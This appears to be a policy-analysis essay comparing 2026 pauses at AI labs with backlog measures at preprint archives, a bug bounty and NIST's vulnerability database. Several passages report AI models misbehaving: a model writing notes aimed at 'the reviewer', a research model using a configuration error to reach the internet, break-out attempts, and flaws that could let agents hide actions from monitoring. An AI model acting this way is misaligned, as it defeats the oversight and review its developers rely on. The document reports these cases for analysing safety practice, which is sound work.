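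Catching a flaw early makes it much easier to undo. In February, Anthropic noticed that a model in training had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. It discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from an earlier copy of the model. If nobody had reviewed the flaw for a month, the company might have had to discard a month of training.

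### Pauses for repairs

Most of the other pauses at AI companies were for security. OpenAI's summer pause followed the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first halted research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way to run code, then decided workload by workload what else could restart. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, while staff strengthened the research environments and extended monitoring.

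OpenAI restarted work in stages. When it announced all this on 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold, pending evidence from smaller runs. Many workloads that used its upcoming Astra model were waiting to move to more secure systems, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first. A company that paused its research agents could also restart them in stages, beginning with the projects whose results reviewers can check most easily.

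Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that other research and work on customer products continued during the pause. Experts told Fortune that the computing for OpenAI's investigation of the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That estimate excludes the delay to research, which OpenAI says was costly but has not put a figure on.

The new monitoring system includes a small, automatic version of a pause for review. When it raises a highest-priority alert, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Slow review therefore stops the work instead of letting unchecked results pile up, as happens in a research backlog. A company could likewise stop any research project whose results had waited too long for review, though the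 limit would have to be days or weeks. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing it covers, an expense that continues long after a pause ends.

OpenAI had also paused access to a single model that summer. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the model, which was trained for long tasks, failed in new ways during limited use inside the company. Existing tests had missed these failures, so OpenAI used them to build new tests. The pause gave OpenAI time to learn what to look for, which also helps reviewers of agent research, but this was possible only because the failures had already appeared in use.

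The next pause came in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. OpenAI resumed training its most capable models on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began, according to the company as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced Model Training After Security Overhaul*, which puts the start at 20 September. NDTV dates the model's access to 2 September, probably a mistake for the 20th. The Associated Press report that KQED carried dates the decision to halt to Friday 25 September, perhaps because OpenAI stopped some runs before others.

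OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes offline training environments and a campaign in which the company's strongest models attacked its defenses. These agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and errors in OpenAI's services. The company patched the flaws, restricted its networks further and told the outside maintainers. So OpenAI paused training but kept agents running to do the repairs.

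The day before that post, METR and another AI safety evaluator, Redwood Research, announced that they had found several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but that the evaluators had not verified the fixes. Their statement covers only the flaws they found, not everything OpenAI repaired in September, but outsiders still have mostly OpenAI's word that the repairs worked.

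A company that repairs flaws until it stops finding them doesn't know how many are left. It could estimate the number by having two teams search separately. Suppose one team finds 40 flaws, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so its 30 are probably about half of all flaws, for a total of about 60. Together the teams found 50, so about 10 remain. If both teams use similar agents, they will tend to find and miss the same flaws, and the true number will be higher. The same method works for errors in research if two reviewers check the same results independently.

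Anthropic's summer pause depended more directly on human review. After its own security incidents, Anthropic paused higher-risk training environments for pre-release models for several weeks and built a program that detects when a model tries to break out. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August. Some high-risk environments stayed paused until a person could review them, and others waited for a better version of the program. Software thus cleared most of the queue and people reviewed the rest, much as supporters of machine-first review propose. Anthropic doesn't say how many environments were waiting for a person or how long they waited.

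In a related effort, from April it moved about 150 product engineers and some researchers to security, reliability and privacy, and gave each team strict criteria to meet before its members could return to their old work. Most teams had met the criteria by early summer.

In November 2026 Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, though no incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that pretraining will not begin before January.

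According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), dozens of Anthropic engineers have moved from building capabilities to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees are following. Smaller-scale research continues and will make up for part of the delay. Amodei says he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January. Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities so far, but that count is weak evidence of safety without an estimate of how many serious vulnerabilities remain.

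Anthropic also introduced something very close to a hold on use. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* reports that the company now waits 14 days before it lets a new frontier model help build later ones, but Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. At the pace assumed for Purdue, one reviewer could check about three results in the ten working days this allows. Two weeks may be enough to notice that a new model behaves strangely, but not to review much of the research behind it.

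### Archives that limited submissions

A public archive, unlike a company, receives papers from anyone. SocArXiv is a free social science archive whose volunteers screen papers but do not peer-review them. In November 2025 it stopped accepting new papers about AI for 90 days, except peer-reviewed work and, case by case, empirical studies of AI in society.

The archive announced the pause as a way to make AI papers faster and easier to reject. Looking back, its director, Cohen (2026), writes that the pause was meant to ease the pressure on moderators, encourage authors to go elsewhere and give the archive time to write a policy. Moderators rejected most AI papers by topic and spent the time they saved on other things, so the pause did not give anyone more time to read each one.

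SocArXiv's *AI Policy* (March 2026) allows authors to use language models for tasks such as translation, copy-editing and data analysis if they disclose it, but bans papers written entirely by a model. It also bans superficial "proposed framework" papers and language models' assessments of AI programs, so parts of the temporary ban became permanent. Moderators may put a doubtful paper on hold and move on to papers that look more like human work. SocArXiv refuses to let software make these judgments, but it expects language models to learn its rules and produce papers that technically comply.

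The pause did not bring the archive's workload back to its old level. In the 30 days to mid-February 2026, around the time the 90-day pause ended, SocArXiv accepted 355 new papers, a rate of about 4,300 a year and 37% above its total for 2025. It was also rejecting a larger share of submissions than it used to. SocArXiv has no figures for total submissions, so nobody can tell whether the load would have been heavier without the pause. Some of the growth may also be good research.

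Papers that one archive turns away can move to another. SocArXiv sends people who submit machine-written papers to aiXiv, which accepts them. Cutts (2026) notes in *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually* that the Center for Open Science suspended submissions to its general preprint server indefinitely in August 2025. Some of the authors it turned away may have submitted to archives that stayed open, adding to their queues.

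arXiv chose a rate cap instead. Since October 2026 each author may submit at most two new papers a month. The archive describes the limit as temporary and says it needs time to work out the best practice for authors who use AI tools and to improve its moderation. According to Cutts, it received a record 40,363 submissions in September 2026, compared with 17,271 in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. It has about 300 volunteer moderators, so in September each had to deal with roughly 135 papers on average.

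The cap had been in place for only a few weeks when Cutts wrote about it, and no figures on its effect seem to be public yet. The effect will depend on how many papers come from people who submit more than two a month. Suppose 30,000 of 40,000 monthly submissions come from authors within the limit, and the other 10,000 come from 2,000 authors who submit five each. The cap would cut the second group's papers to 4,000 and the total to 34,000, a fall of 15%. Submissions would have to fall by about 40% to return to the earlier average of roughly 24,000 a month that Physics Today gives.

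Co-authors could also get around the cap by taking turns submitting. If the cap counts only the papers that each person uploads, four co-authors could submit eight a month between them. A cap on each author also can't guarantee that arrivals stay within the clearance rate, because the number of authors can grow.

A cap has an advantage over a pause because it makes authors choose which papers to submit. Someone with six papers and two slots has a reason to submit the best two, and usually knows better than a moderator which those are. But authors may instead choose the papers most likely to pass review.

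arXiv also lets each author have no more than three active submissions. If "active" covers papers still waiting for a decision, this limit adjusts to the speed of review. An author whose papers each waited two months could submit no more than three every two months, or 1.5 a month. A company could likewise let each team of agents have, say, five unreviewed results at a time. The agents would slow down when reviewers fell behind and speed up when they caught up, without anyone having to estimate either rate in advance.

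### Security flaws that arrived faster than repairs

In the spring of 2026, the Internet Bug Bounty stopped taking submissions. The program had paid outsiders for reporting flaws in widely used software since 2012. It had awarded more than $1.5 million, about 80% to people who found new flaws and 20% to support repairs. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* quotes the platform HackerOne as saying that AI had shifted the balance between findings and the capacity to repair them. The program said it would use the pause to reconsider its structure and incentives.

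Reports continued to arrive after the pause ended payments for them. Node.js, software that runs programs on web servers, was among the first projects to lose its funding, and its team still accepts and sorts reports without paying for them. Other programs had already closed or narrowed their intake. Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026) reports that the developers of curl, a tool for transferring data, left the program in January because of a deluge of reports, and that Google stopped accepting AI-generated reports in March.

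Companies that run such programs have since turned to stricter vetting and automated filters, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*, and HackerOne offers agents that check whether a reported flaw is real. Filters help with false reports, but someone still has to repair the real flaws. Similarly, when a reviewer finds an error in agent research, someone has to correct the result and everything that rests on it, so a pause that allows only for reading time may be too short.

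The US National Vulnerability Database could not refuse new reports in this way. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the database, which lists publicly reported security flaws and adds details such as each flaw's severity and the products it affects. Attackers can exploit a flaw whether or not the database describes it, so refusing new reports would mainly hurt the people defending their systems.

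From early 2024, a backlog built up of software flaws to which NIST had not yet added details in its National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Despite occasional optimistic updates over the next two years, the backlog never cleared, according to Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026). In 2025 NIST's analysts processed nearly 42,000 flaws, 45% more than in any earlier year (NIST, 2026). But about 48,000 new ones were published that year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026), so the analysts still fell behind by about 6,000.

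Early in 2026 submissions were running nearly a third higher again. If they stay that high, about 64,000 flaws will arrive in 2026, and the analysts will have to work about 50% faster than in 2025 to keep the backlog from growing.

On 15 April 2026 NIST stopped trying to analyze every software flaw. It now gives priority to flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, flaws in software the federal government uses, and flaws in critical software. It moved backlogged flaws published before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled". This emptied the queue without anyone having analyzed the flaws in it, which NIST openly acknowledges.

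Two features of the new system would suit a research backlog. NIST had always dealt first with flaws that attackers were exploiting, so none of these were stuck in the backlog when it gave up on the rest. And because its criteria may miss something important, anyone can email NIST to request analysis of a particular flaw. A company could likewise let any team that depends on an unread result request a review. NIST's first criterion, whether attackers are exploiting a flaw, would be harder to copy, because errors in safety research may stay hidden until deployment, while attackers reveal which software flaws matter by using them.

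### Repair lists and continuing inflows

| Case | What stopped | Length | Terms of restart | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Changes to training environments | About a month | Each repaired environment passes a new review | Some flawed environments still got through |
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | Reinforcement learning on the latest models for deployment | Two weeks | Stronger security and monitoring | Staged restart, then another pause in September |
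| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | A new detection program or manual review | Most training back by 31 August, some environments still waiting |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training of the most capable models | 11 days | Confidence in additional safeguards | Training back on 1 October |
| Anthropic, from November 2026 | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks | Satisfactory progress by January | Delay still running in early December |
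| SocArXiv, from November 2025 | Most papers about AI | About three months | A fixed period, used to write a policy | More papers accepted than before, stricter rules |
| Internet Bug Bounty, from spring 2026 | Paid reports of flaws | Open-ended | New structure and incentives | Some projects still take reports but don't pay |
| arXiv, from October 2026 | More than two new papers per author a month | Temporary | New practices and better moderation tools | Too early to tell |
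| US vulnerability database, from April 2026 | Routine analysis of every flaw | Open-ended | None; backlog handled as resources allow | Older backlog mostly unscheduled |

The AI companies' pauses were short partly because staff could finish the work. Once staff have patched a flaw or sealed off a network, they usually don't have to do it again, so the company can restart without facing the same list of tasks.

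But these lists were not really finite either. OpenAI needed a second pause within weeks of the first, and its agents then found flaws that the summer repairs had not fixed. More capable models are better at finding ways out, so a system secure enough for one model may not be for the next. The list grows again with each new model, though probably more slowly than a queue of papers.

An archive receives new papers every day, and reviewing one doesn't make the next quicker to review. A pause can even add to the later workload. If an archive that receives 10,000 papers a month closes for three months, and authors hold on to half of the papers they would have submitted, 15,000 papers will arrive on top of the normal flow when it reopens. SocArXiv reduced this risk by encouraging authors to submit elsewhere and by keeping some of its restrictions after the pause.

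A company that stopped its research agents would avoid that surge, because idle agents produce nothing to submit later. When it restarted them, it would still face new results at the old rate or faster. This is most like Anthropic's situation in April, when new environments were also going to keep coming after the freeze. Anthropic used that month to repair its existing environments and to write the specification and review process that later ones have to pass. The repairs dealt with the flaws it found, and the new process may keep helping as long as reviewers apply it properly.

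The terms for restarting matter too. A fixed period such as SocArXiv's is easy for outsiders to check, but it can end before the work is finished. A condition such as OpenAI's confidence in its safeguards lets the pause last as long as necessary, but only OpenAI can say when the condition has been met, and the company loses ground to its rivals every day it waits. Anthropic's April rule is harder to relax because it applied to each environment separately, so an environment that had not passed review stayed out of training even after the freeze ended and other work resumed.
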